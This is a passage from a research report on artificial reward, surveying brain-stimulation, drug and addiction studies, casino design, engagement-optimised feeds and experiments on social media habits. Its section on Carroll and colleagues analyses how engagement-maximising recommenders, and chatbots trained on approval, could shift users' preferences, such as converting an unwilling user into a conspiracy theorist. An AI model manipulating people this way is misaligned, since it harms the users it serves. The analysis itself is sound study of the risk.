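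*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) describes an experiment much closer to the legend of rats starving to death for brain stimulation. Hungry rats had one short session a day in which they could press levers for food or for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they began to starve. Turchin and Denkenberger note that the researchers recorded weight loss rather than deaths, because they needed live rats at the end.

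This experiment is good evidence that stimulation can override one of the most basic forms of self-preservation. But the rats had to choose between food and stimulation in the same short period, so the results don't show what they would have done if food had been available all day. They might have stopped to eat, just as a rat that presses for 26 hours eventually stops to sleep.

Animals also do not always seek the strongest stimulation available. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers. Both delivered the same brief burst of current, but one made the next burst slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. The published records of two rats, one lasting six hours and the other four, show each rat switching between the levers to keep the current within a fairly narrow range.

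Newer methods have produced similar results. In *optogenetics*, researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then activate them through an optic fibre. This is far more selective than using an electrode. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) found that mice would press a lever to stimulate dopamine neurons and, unlike mice pressing for food, did not slow down as they received more stimulation. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pressing, as if they were trying to keep the rate of stimulation steady. This suggests that an animal may not want ever stronger stimulation, even if it never tires of being stimulated.

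### Monkeys with unlimited drugs

Deaths like those attributed to Olds and Milner's rats did occur in drug experiments. Johanson and colleagues (1976, quoted in Turchin and Denkenberger) let rhesus monkeys inject themselves with stimulants through a catheter for 23 hours a day. Most of the monkeys with access to cocaine or any of three amphetamines survived less than five days. Only one, which received l-amphetamine, one of the milder forms, lived beyond 15 days. Three of the five monkeys with access to diethylpropion, a weaker stimulant prescribed to suppress appetite, were still alive when the experiment ended after about four weeks.

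The monkeys' eating also varied. One that had access for 29 days ate less at first, but by the thirteenth day it was eating its usual amount, and after that its food intake had no systematic relation to how much of the drug it took. Another never again ate more than 20% of what it had eaten before. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that overdose killed some of the monkeys and starvation killed others.

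These deaths don't reliably measure how much the monkeys preferred the drug to food, because stimulants suppress appetite and strain the heart whatever the animal prefers. A monkey on amphetamine may stop eating because it isn't hungry, and it may die because it cannot tell that the next dose will be fatal. An electrode has no such chemical effects on the rest of the body, so the weight loss in Routtenberg and Lindy's rats is clearer evidence about motivation, even though the monkeys fared worse.

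An animal's willingness to inject a drug is also a limited guide to the drug's danger to people. Johanson and Balster (1978) collected results from laboratories that had tested more than 90 compounds on monkeys. They counted a drug as rewarding if more than half the monkeys took more of it than of salt water at any dose tested. The monkeys mostly took the drugs that people abuse, with exceptions such as LSD. But the test could not rank the drugs by how much trouble they cause, since heroin and codeine gave similar results although heroin causes much more.

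*Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes rats that could take cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. The one-hour rats took a steady amount, while the six-hour rats took more from day to day. Researchers also measured each rat's *reward threshold*, the smallest electrical current to the brain that it would work to receive. In the six-hour rats, the threshold rose before cocaine use did and had not returned to normal by the next session. The paper interprets this as a growing deficit in the reward system, which would make other rewards less effective too. The order of events fits that interpretation but does not prove it, because the cocaine could have caused both changes separately.

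An animal's pursuit of a drug also depends on what else it can do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. Saccharin has no calories, so these rats were choosing one stand-in for a good outcome over another. Still, the behavior of an animal alone in a cage with a drug lever doesn't show that nothing could compete with the drug.

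### Did human patients enjoy it?

The few human cases come from people who were already ill. From the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in psychiatric and neurological patients and gave some of them buttons to stimulate themselves. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he reported that stimulating the septal area could feel good, with sexual overtones. Yet the button that one patient pressed most often stimulated part of the thalamus and irritated him. He said he felt on the verge of recalling a memory, and he kept pressing the button to try to retrieve it.

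Heath's best-known patient, called B-19 in the reports, was a young man whom Heath was trying to make heterosexual. Moan and Heath (1972) reported that B-19 stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took the device away. Heath described him as euphoric, but Heath was not a neutral observer, and the patient can no longer be interviewed. Kent Berridge, whose experiments on rats separated wanting from liking, has since argued that the reports contain little sign that the stimulation felt intensely pleasant. He thinks B-19 may mainly have felt a strong urge to press the button again and an increased interest in sex.

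The clearest description of neglect comes from a case report by Portenoy and colleagues (1986), which Turchin and Denkenberger quote. A woman with intractable pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a dial to adjust the current. She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which became stronger when she ran it at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though these bursts did not bring her to orgasm. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current, although at full strength it gave her episodes of racing heartbeat and neurological symptoms.

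She also begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back each time after a short break. During the last two years the report covers, her compulsive use was accompanied by anxiety attacks, feelings of unreality, excessive water drinking and almost complete inactivity.

She seems to have liked the stimulation, at least at first, since the report describes the sensations as pleasurable. But pleasure alone doesn't explain her behaviour very well. She kept using the device after its use had become associated with anxiety, and she repeatedly tried to have it taken from her. Both behaviours would make sense if she had come to want the stimulation more than she liked it. Pain relief, the purpose of the implant, might also explain them, and could have brought her back to the dial even if nothing about the stimulation had been erotic. One case can't show how much each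 contributed.

The stimulator delivered the current she selected without fault until she interfered with it. Her doctors had given her control of the dial to relieve her pain. That control also let her raise the current whenever she felt the urge, and a more reliable device would have let her do so more consistently.

### A model in which the drug's value never stops rising

The neuroscientist David Redish proposed an explanation for this kind of escalation in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Redish suggested that an addictive drug adds a dopamine signal, D, which learning cannot cancel. In simplified form:

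prediction error = the larger of (r + γV(next) − V(now) + D) and D

The first expression is the ordinary prediction error with the drug's signal added. The second keeps the error from falling below D, however well the animal has learned to expect the drug.

The floor keeps the value of taking the drug from levelling off. If D = 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the drug brings no ordinary reward and leads to nothing else of value, then without the floor the value would level off at 1, as it would for an ordinary reward of size 1. The floor keeps the error at 1 every time, so the value rises by 0.1 with each use.

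| Uses of the drug | Value without the floor | Value with the floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 10 |

If the drug also brings some ordinary reward, say r = 0.5, the first error is 1.5 and the value rises faster at first. Once the value reaches 0.5, the error stays at its minimum and each further use adds 0.1, the least that any use can add.

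Suppose the person values an evening with friends at 5. The drug's value exceeds this at the fifty-first use, even though the evening is as rewarding as before. Given enough uses, the drug would come to be valued above anything with a finite value, including food and safety. The model thus describes how a technology could weaken someone's motivation for everything else without making anything else less rewarding. Under the idea of a growing reward deficit, by contrast, other rewards lose some of their effect.

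Researchers can test Redish's model with Kamin's procedure, in which an established cue blocks learning about a new one. In the model, every dose of cocaine produces an error of at least D, so a new cue should gain value however well the old one predicts the drug, and blocking should not occur.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, taught rats that one cue went with cocaine and then presented a second cue alongside the first. The first cue blocked learning about the second, much as it would have done with food. Marks and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested a related prediction. If even a small dose forces the reward prediction error above zero, cutting the dose should not lower the value rats place on the lever that delivers it. But the rats did come to value the lever less.

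These results are evidence against the floor, the part of the model that produces unlimited growth. Drugs may still disturb learning, and the effects may differ between drugs and between animals. *The absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders* (Jaffe and colleagues, 2014), for example, reported that blocking was missing in rats that responded strongly for nicotine. But the claim that artificial reward must gain value without limit needs better support than this model, because its prediction failed in cocaine-taking rats.

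### Why some animals carry on despite punishment

Drugs affect many parts of the brain and body, so it is hard to know whether dopamine alone can cause compulsive use. *Disruption of Dopamine Homeostasis by Psychostimulants* notes that nicotine, alcohol and opioids raise dopamine only indirectly, through other receptors, and that other chemical systems contribute to addiction. Optogenetics lets researchers stimulate dopamine neurons without any drug.

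Pascoli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, let mice press a lever to switch on their own dopamine neurons. Once the mice were pressing regularly, the researchers added electric shocks. Roughly 60% of the mice kept pressing, and the rest largely gave up. In the persistent mice, the connections to the dorsal striatum from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing up outcomes, had become stronger. When the researchers strengthened these connections in mice that had given up, the mice resumed pressing despite the shocks. Weakening the connections in the persistent mice made them press less. These experiments are much better evidence that the stronger connections cause persistence than the original difference between the two groups.

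*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes a similar experiment, in which every third stimulation came with a half-second shock to the feet for an hour on each of three days. Again, some mice quickly cut down and others kept going. Before any shocks, the researchers had raised the number of times a mouse had to poke its nose into a hole for a single stimulation until it gave up. The two groups gave up at similar numbers, so the effort a mouse would make for stimulation did not predict whether it would also accept pain. The groups had, however, differed in how much stimulation they obtained during training. An algorithm sorted the mice into the two groups, and it would tend to produce groups even if the mice lay along a continuous range.

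A smaller share of rats appears to persist with cocaine. *Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior* describes a study by Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues that gave rats three tests based on the diagnosis of addiction in people. The tests measured whether a rat kept seeking cocaine when a signal indicated that none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it continued when the dose came with punishment. According to *Animal Models of Compulsive Eating Behavior*, rats behaved like addicted people only after prolonged exposure, and even then only about 17% of Deroche-Gamonet's rats met all three criteria.

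The same stimulation, in the same cage, can make one mouse compulsive and leave another able to stop. Laboratory mice are genetically very similar, so chance differences in how connections in the brain change may decide which mice become compulsive. This is partly why Pascoli and colleagues put "stochastic" in their title. People differ far more in their genes and circumstances, so we should expect their responses to vary at least as much. A trial that reported only the average effect of a stimulating device could easily miss serious harm to a minority.

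The motivation to seek stimulation can also fade quickly. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice rapidly pressed less once pressing no longer triggered the light that excited these neurons. That is encouraging, but people with an addiction often relapse long after their last dose, usually in places full of reminders of the drug, and an experimental cage contains few such reminders.

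### What present devices can do

*Deep brain stimulation* is the nearest medical equivalent of Olds's electrodes. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered device in the chest. Doctors widely use it to treat Parkinson's disease, usually targeting circuits that control movement. Turchin and Denkenberger put its price at $30,000–50,000 in 2018 and report a 3% chance of bleeding in the brain and a 3–5% chance of an infection that requires a second operation. They reasonably conclude that hardly anyone would have the surgery just for pleasure.

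Some researchers have stimulated the reward system to treat depression. Schlaepfer and colleagues (2013) targeted the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that also supports vigorous self-stimulation in rats. Six of their seven patients improved substantially, but the study had no comparison group. Dougherty and colleagues (2015) stimulated another part of the reward system, the ventral striatum and the fibres above it, in a trial with 30 patients. Those receiving current did not respond significantly more often than those whose device was secretly off. Results for addiction are similar. Bach and colleagues (2023) stimulated the nucleus accumbens in 12 people with severe alcohol addiction and found no significant difference in the time before they first drank again, although some secondary measures improved.

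If current in these regions reliably produced bliss, such a trial would be hard to run, since patients would know at once whether the device was on. Timing is one likely reason for the difference from Olds's rats. A therapeutic stimulator usually runs continuously at settings that a clinician chooses, so the patient has no rewarded action to repeat. The woman with the dial could change the current at any moment and feel the result, as a rat with a lever can.

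*Focused ultrasound* can reach the same regions without surgery. Many beams of sound pass through the skull and meet at a small point deep in the brain. At high intensity they destroy tissue, but at low intensity they temporarily alter the activity of neurons, in ways that researchers don't yet fully understand. Ultrasound has made depth much less of a barrier since 2018, when Turchin and Denkenberger thought the depth of the reward system protected it from most devices outside the skull. They mentioned that a device that passes a weak current through the scalp can consist of a nine-volt battery and two wires, but that it does not cause euphoria.

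*Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation* (Rezai et al., 2025) describes a trial in which eight people with severe opioid addiction each received a single 20-minute session of low-intensity ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens. Ninety days later, their reported craving for opioids had fallen by 91%. All eight knew they had received the treatment, and they were in a clinical programme that gave them close attention. Without a sham group, we can't tell how much of the change the ultrasound caused. The deep brain stimulation trials give good reason for caution, because promising results there shrank once researchers added a comparison group.

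*Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (Yaakub, Fouragnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment, not a treatment trial, in 26 healthy adults. The volunteers played a game in which they had to learn which choices were rewarded, after each of three sessions: ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, ultrasound to a different region, and a sham. Ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens changed how they learned from rewards and how often they repeated a choice that had just been rewarded. Ultrasound from outside the skull can therefore influence human reward learning, at least for a short time.

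Neither study comes close to wireheading. The researchers chose the dose and timing, research laboratories supplied the equipment and expertise, and the clinical aim was to make people want a drug less. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine more extreme methods, including arrays of tiny electrodes, particles that settle in the reward system, and implants that users gradually steer towards it. These methods remain speculative, but some of the reasoning is useful for a product that might reach consumers. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that users tend to raise the dose when they control it, and they cite a proposal to legally limit the strength of stimulation and build in periods when the device switches off.

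To resemble Olds's box, a consumer ultrasound device would probably have to be cheap enough to own, produce an effect that people noticed and wanted again, and respond immediately when they pressed a button, none of which is true of today's systems. Engineers may bring the price down just by trying to make treatment available at home, without intending to create anything addictive. No one yet knows whether ultrasound can produce an effect that people want to repeat, because participants in these studies could not trigger the stimulation themselves, and the studies were not designed to test whether they would keep doing so.

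## Feeds, games and gambling machines built to hold attention

*Engagement optimisation* is a much cheaper way for companies to keep people coming back than electrodes or ultrasound. It means automatically tuning a product to raise measured use, such as time spent. Casinos did much the same with slower tools before social media existed, and their machines show clearly how the parts work together.

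### From the casino to the feed

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the heavy players she met said they no longer played to win but to stay in "the zone", a state of absorption in which they forgot their worries and other people and lost track of time. The industry called its goal "time on device".

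Casinos earn more from gambling machines when players stay longer and bet faster. Suppose a machine pays back 90% of the money staked, and a player bets 50 cents ten times a minute. In an hour she stakes $300 and loses $30 on average. The casino can double its income by keeping her for a second hour, or raise her hourly loss to $45 by letting her bet 15 times a minute. It could also take more from each bet, but then she would run out of money sooner.

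The outcome of each spin is random, so under the learning rule described earlier, the player's prediction errors never disappear. Designers can add to this effect by making a jackpot symbol stop just above or below the winning line more often than it would on a mechanical reel, because a chip determines the outcome and the reels only display it. Machines with many lines also pay out small amounts very often. A player who bets a dollar and gets back 30 cents has lost 70 cents, but the machine may still play its winning music.

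Older gambling machines made players pause to insert coins, pull a lever or wait for an attendant to pay them. Banknote readers, buttons and electronic credit removed most of these pauses. A pause gives players a moment to decide whether to go on. When there is no pause, they can keep playing without deciding to.

Social media feeds have similar features. With infinite scroll, new posts load before the reader reaches the bottom, and with autoplay the next video starts by itself. A message from a friend or a very funny video turns up unpredictably among duller items, even if nobody planned it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) compare social media with gambling apps in the policy brief *Digital addiction* because both are always available and companies continuously refine both through A/B testing. They add that a feature which raises use may also make the product more valuable to users, so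 longer use does not prove harm.

Casinos came to record individual bets through loyalty cards, and a feed can record what it showed each person, how long they looked at it and what was on the screen when they left. Suppose people spend 40 minutes a day on a feed, and the company tests one small change at a time on a random group of them. A shorter gap between videos raises use by 2%, so the company keeps it. After twenty changes of that size, daily use is 40 × 1.02²⁰, or about 59 minutes. Real gains would not keep compounding like this, because a day has only so many hours. But use can grow this way without anyone deciding that people should watch for 19 more minutes or knowing why any change worked. Because the test measures only time spent, it would keep a change that only made the videos harder to leave as well as one that made them more enjoyable.

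### Software that looks ahead

A recommender can select whatever will keep a person watching longest today, or whatever will produce the most viewing over several weeks. The second calculation includes how the person changes during those weeks.

The table shows the total minutes that three invented items hold a user. Item A holds her for 10 minutes a day. Item B holds her for 8 minutes on the first day and one minute more each day, reaching 37 minutes on day 30. Item C is clickbait, which holds her for 14 minutes on the first day but only 6 minutes a day after that, because she has learned to distrust the headlines.

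| Days counted | Item A | Item B | Item C | Largest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 14 | C |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 26 | A |
| 7 | 70 | 77 | 50 | B |
| 30 | 300 | 675 | 188 | B |

Software that counts minutes of use over 30 days will select B, which brings in more than twice as many as A. It needs only records of how long earlier users spent on each item, not a concept of habit. The minutes also don't show why use of B grows. B could be a chess course that gets more interesting as the user improves, or a game that fills her evenings because she has stopped seeing her friends.

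Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. In the usual model of decision-making software, a fixed function assigns a reward to each action in each situation, and the software looks for the plan with the largest total. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The software's actions can change θ. One natural aim is then to maximise

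total reward = R(θ₀, step 0) + R(θ₁, step 1) + R(θ₂, step 2) + …

where the person judges each step as she is at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders pursue roughly this aim when companies train them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise total engagement. Each click comes from the user as she is at the time, including any way in which the recommender has already changed her.

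In their example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the idea, so the first step of influence scores −100. Once he has changed, he likes conspiracy material, and each further step scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, influencing him breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three. A system that plans over three or more steps therefore scores highest by converting him, although he would have objected at the start.

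Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, then every plan that is optimal over a long enough period changes the person. Similarly, item B in the table produces fewer total minutes than A over three days, but its daily minutes overtake A's, so its total must be higher over a long enough period.

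The one-day recommender in the table picks the clickbait, so making the software short-sighted is not a reliable remedy. A longer horizon can let the software account for the later effects of annoying people, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But it can also reward the software for slowly changing its users, so no horizon is safe in general.

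Judging everything by what the person wanted at the start also causes problems. The earlier discussion of the video app used a similar standard, defining the user's aim as what she would have said before opening it. That definition works reasonably well for one evening, but over years it could hold people to preferences they have outgrown. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for such systems and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system so cautious that it may do nothing useful. They extend the analysis to chatbots trained on people's approval.

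These results show which plan is best for a given aim, not that any company's recommender has changed its users. A real system might plan over only a single session, or never try the sequence of items that would change someone. But a company without planning software would also choose item B if it ran each A/B test for 30 days and kept the version with the most total minutes.

### A simulated creature that never gets to its higher needs

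*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses a small simulation to explore what engagement optimisation might do to a life as a whole. A simulated creature searches a grid for squares that meet its needs. These follow Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, from bodily needs through safety, belonging and esteem to self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's potential. Satisfaction of each need gradually declines, and the creature always attends to its lowest unmet need. Each square has a *salience*, which is how strongly it attracts the creature, and a *replenishment rate*, which is how quickly it meets the need.

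In the supportive version, the squares that attracted the creature most also satisfied it fastest. In the adversarial version, Lehman added squares that strongly attracted the creature but satisfied its need for belonging slowly. These squares represent superstimuli such as an endless social feed.

To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the creature is 9 points short of belonging and every need falls by 0.1 points a step. A good square adds 1 point a step, a net gain of 0.9, so the creature is satisfied after 10 steps. A poor square adds 0.25, a net gain of 0.15, so it takes 60 steps. By then each of the creature's other needs has fallen by 6 points rather than 1, so it is more likely to have to leave because of hunger or danger before it gets to esteem.

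In Lehman's simulations, the creature in the adversarial version spent more time engaged and met fewer of its needs on average. The more slowly the added squares replenished belonging, the fewer needs the creature met.

Lehman then started from the supportive version and let software adjust the belonging squares. Adjusting them to meet the creature's needs also raised engagement. When the software aimed for engagement instead, both rose for a while, but then it filled the grid with attractive, unsatisfying squares and the creature met fewer needs. A company that checked its users' well-being only during the early gains might conclude that engagement was a good measure of well-being.

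The simulation doesn't show that feeds have this effect on people. The creature follows a fixed rule and never learns that an attractive square is a poor source of belonging, whereas people sometimes delete apps that disappoint them. Lehman calls the results intuitive given the assumptions and doesn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy is literally true. The creature remains as motivated as before, like a person with a drug addiction, but it spends its effort on one need and has little time for higher needs.

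### Paying people to use their phones less

Researchers need an experiment to estimate how much of people's actual use is unwanted. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and the researchers followed them for several months in 2020. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

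The three economists define "addiction" as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. A product is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want it more later. She has a self-control problem if she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. They designed a separate treatment to detect each problem and assigned both treatments at random.

To detect habit formation, they paid people in one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Without a habit, use would have returned to normal once the payments stopped.

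To test self-control, the experiment gave another group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, starting the next day. In most cases users couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they expected to break their own plans without it.

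Participants also seem to have understood the habit without acting on it. They correctly predicted that the payment would reduce their use after it ended. People who took full account of the habit would have started cutting back when the researchers announced the payment, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut back early by only about 12% of the amount the economists' model predicted for such people.

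The economists estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%. This is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits because using the apps in one period forms a habit that raises use in later ones. The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day. About a third of that reduction carried over into the next period, and about 63% of that third into the one after. If the carry-over kept shrinking at that rate, each minute cut in one period would cut about 0.9 minutes in all later periods combined. By this rough calculation, someone whose limits cut her use by 22 minutes a day in every period would eventually use the apps about 22 × 1.9, or 42, minutes a day less. The full model, which makes more detailed assumptions, gives 48.

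Allcott and colleagues caution that the experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic, that the participants were volunteers, and that the surveys encouraged them to set limits in line with their ideal use. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults more closely raised the estimate. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, and short videos have become much more popular since the experiment.

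The average hides large differences between people. According to the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company or regulator that looked only at the average would miss the second group.

A payment of roughly $2.30 a day per person was enough to remove 56 minutes of use, while Olds's rats accepted painful shocks to reach a lever that stimulated their brains. Much of the time people spend on these apps therefore seems fairly easy to displace. The comparison doesn't show whether this is true of the heaviest users, who may have cut back least, or of the 61% of use that remained.

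### Quitting alone and quitting together

Reducing use made people feel a little better. In the 2020 experiment, the paid group's score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance, as was the 0.04 standard deviation improvement in the group with the limit tool.

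Allcott and colleagues report effects of similar size from two experiments in which people stopped using a platform altogether. In a 2020 study, leaving Facebook for four weeks improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, five more weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. These effects are small for activities that take up hours of people's days, and some use may do good. Scientific American reports a study of more than 100,000 Australian students in which older adolescents who used social media moderately after school scored higher on well-being than those who did not use it at all. This association does not show that social media caused the difference, because students with more friends may have more reason to use it.

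Few people leave social media platforms, even if leaving would make them slightly happier. Self-control may be part of the reason, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested another explanation, that people stay because quitting while their friends remain would leave them out of their friends' conversations. A user might therefore prefer that the platform didn't exist and still be right to use it as long as it does.

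Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students three questions about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using a procedure that gave the students a financial reason to answer honestly. They first asked how much money each user would need to deactivate her account on her own. They then asked how much she would need if all the other participating students at her university had also been asked to deactivate theirs for money. Finally, they asked whether she would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all the participating students, including herself, deactivate their accounts. The researchers promised to carry out this mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

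| Situation | Average for TikTok users | Average for Instagram users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user leaves alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The user leaves after the others have also been asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leave, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform. TikTok is worth $55 to its average user when others have it (first row), but she would be $24 better off if nobody had it (last row). The $79 difference roughly measures how much worse it is to be without TikTok while others have it than for nobody to have it. Users who would prefer a world without the platform most often said they still used it because they feared missing out.

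To check whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of other people putting down their phones, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation and map apps, whose non-users lose little when others use them. Students placed a large positive value on keeping these apps for everyone. The social media results have a selection problem. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey joined the deactivation study, and people who already wanted to leave may have been keener to join. However, students put the chance of the mass Instagram deactivation at only about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

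Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people can fall into this trap without making mistakes or lacking self-control, and that it gives companies a reason to make life worse for people without the product. Such a user opens the app because her friends are there, so a time limit would do little for her.

### Is heavy use an addiction?

The experiments use "addiction" in an economist's sense, which requires neither withdrawal nor illness. Some economists have modelled addiction as a rational choice. Doctors define it more strictly. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people have difficulty controlling a behaviour and persist despite harmful consequences. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that neither the DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's classification, the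 ICD-11, includes social media addiction.

The ICD-11 defines gaming disorder as impaired control over gaming, giving it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing or playing more despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair a person's life and normally last at least 12 months. Hours of play alone are not enough for a diagnosis. A student who plays for six hours on a Saturday and then goes to dinner with friends doesn't qualify, but someone who plays for four hours a day and has stopped going to work might. These criteria come close to what this report means by lost motivation and self-preservation because they depend on what the person has given up.

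Questionnaires on social media often ask about something milder. Many build on six proposed components of addiction:

- *salience*, or preoccupation with the activity
- *mood modification*, or using it to change how one feels
- *tolerance*, or needing more of it
- *withdrawal*, or feeling bad without it
- *conflict* with other people or activities
- *relapse* after attempts to cut down

Allcott and colleagues surveyed their participants on such behaviours and found that 84% often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% at least one sign of more severe addiction. But one of the moderate signs was checking the phone immediately on waking. Over 70% did this, and using the phone as an alarm clock would be enough to explain it.

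Gunschera (2026) argues that a definition based on similar symptoms risks treating normal behaviour as a disease while missing whatever brain processes sustain harmful use. People who have fallen in love might also score highly for preoccupation, mood changes and distress at separation. A high score may still identify someone who needs help, but it doesn't show that their use works like a drug addiction.

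In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. SocPortal's *Instagram users overestimate their "addiction" to the social network, study reveals* reports that 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted and 5% strongly agreed that they were, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. That 2% is about eight people, so the exact share is uncertain, and younger users might differ.

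Anderson and Wood think most excessive use is habit. A person with a habit responds to a cue, for example by picking up the phone whenever she sits down, and may feel no craving. She may be able to change the habit by leaving the phone in another room, whereas an addicted person would be more likely to go and get it.

Calling a habit an addiction may also do harm. Anderson and Wood counted 4,383 news items that used the phrase "social media addiction" and only 50 that used "social media habit". They also studied 824 users, some of whom they led to think of their use as an addiction. These users felt less control over their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. The study didn't measure how much people used Instagram afterwards, so it can't show that calling their use an addiction makes them use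 it more.

The Independent reported an objection to the low figure. If everyone checks their phone constantly and answers notifications at once, people may no longer see this as an impairment and so may not report it. That is a fair criticism of any questionnaire that asks people to judge their own impairment, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near 18%, because users who call themselves addicted may be repeating what they have read.

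The economists' and psychologists' results are compatible, because someone can spend 48 minutes a day in a way she would rather not and still have no disorder. Blame does not depend on the diagnosis either. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms, although no medical manual lists the condition at issue.

### Lost hours and lost motivation

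Most of this evidence concerns time and mood. Losing an hour a day to a feed and feeling slightly worse are both harms, but neither means that a person has become less willing to make an effort. She may work as hard as ever in the remaining hours. To test motivation, an experiment would need to give people a demanding task and compare how long they persisted after a few weeks with and without the feed. Allcott and colleagues asked participants about concentration, which is close to motivation but not the same, since a person may find it hard to concentrate on her accounts and still work on them every evening.

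The study provides some evidence about sleep, a form of self-care. Participants reported losing less sleep to their phones with either the payment or the limits. The researchers assigned these treatments at random, so the treatments probably caused the change. But the participants knew what the study was about and may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

Schüll's interviews with gamblers provide stronger examples of self-neglect. Some players described gambling for so long that they ignored hunger, exhaustion or a full bladder. She also describes casino security footage in which people keep playing while a man lies unconscious at their feet. Many of the players she interviewed had sought help for their gambling, so their accounts show that absorption can become this extreme but can't establish how often it does.

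The most extreme reports are of people dying while playing video games. In *Sudden gamer death*, Kuperczko, Kenyeres and colleagues (2022) searched the internet for nonviolent deaths during play and found 24, one from 1982 and the rest from 2002 to 2021. The victims were 11 to 40 years old, all but one were male, and half died in internet cafés. *A Systematic Review of the Association of Internet Gaming Disorder* describes the games as competitive and mentally intense, and the players as so absorbed that they neglected thirst, hunger and rest. One plausible medical explanation is that sitting still for many hours caused a blood clot that traveled to the lungs. Another is that stress and lack of sleep disturbed the heart's rhythm.

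Press reports alone can't show that gaming caused these deaths, since some people will die while playing by coincidence. If 100 million young men each played for an hour a day, and one in 100,000 of them died suddenly each year from causes unrelated to games, there would be 1,000 such deaths a year. About 42 would happen during play if the deaths were spread evenly over the day. A search that found 24 cases in four decades must therefore have missed many deaths during play, and it probably found the most newsworthy ones. Individual cases are better evidence when the player went without sleep and food for very long periods and then died of something that such neglect can cause. If those reports are accurate, the game held the player's attention so well that he failed to look after himself.

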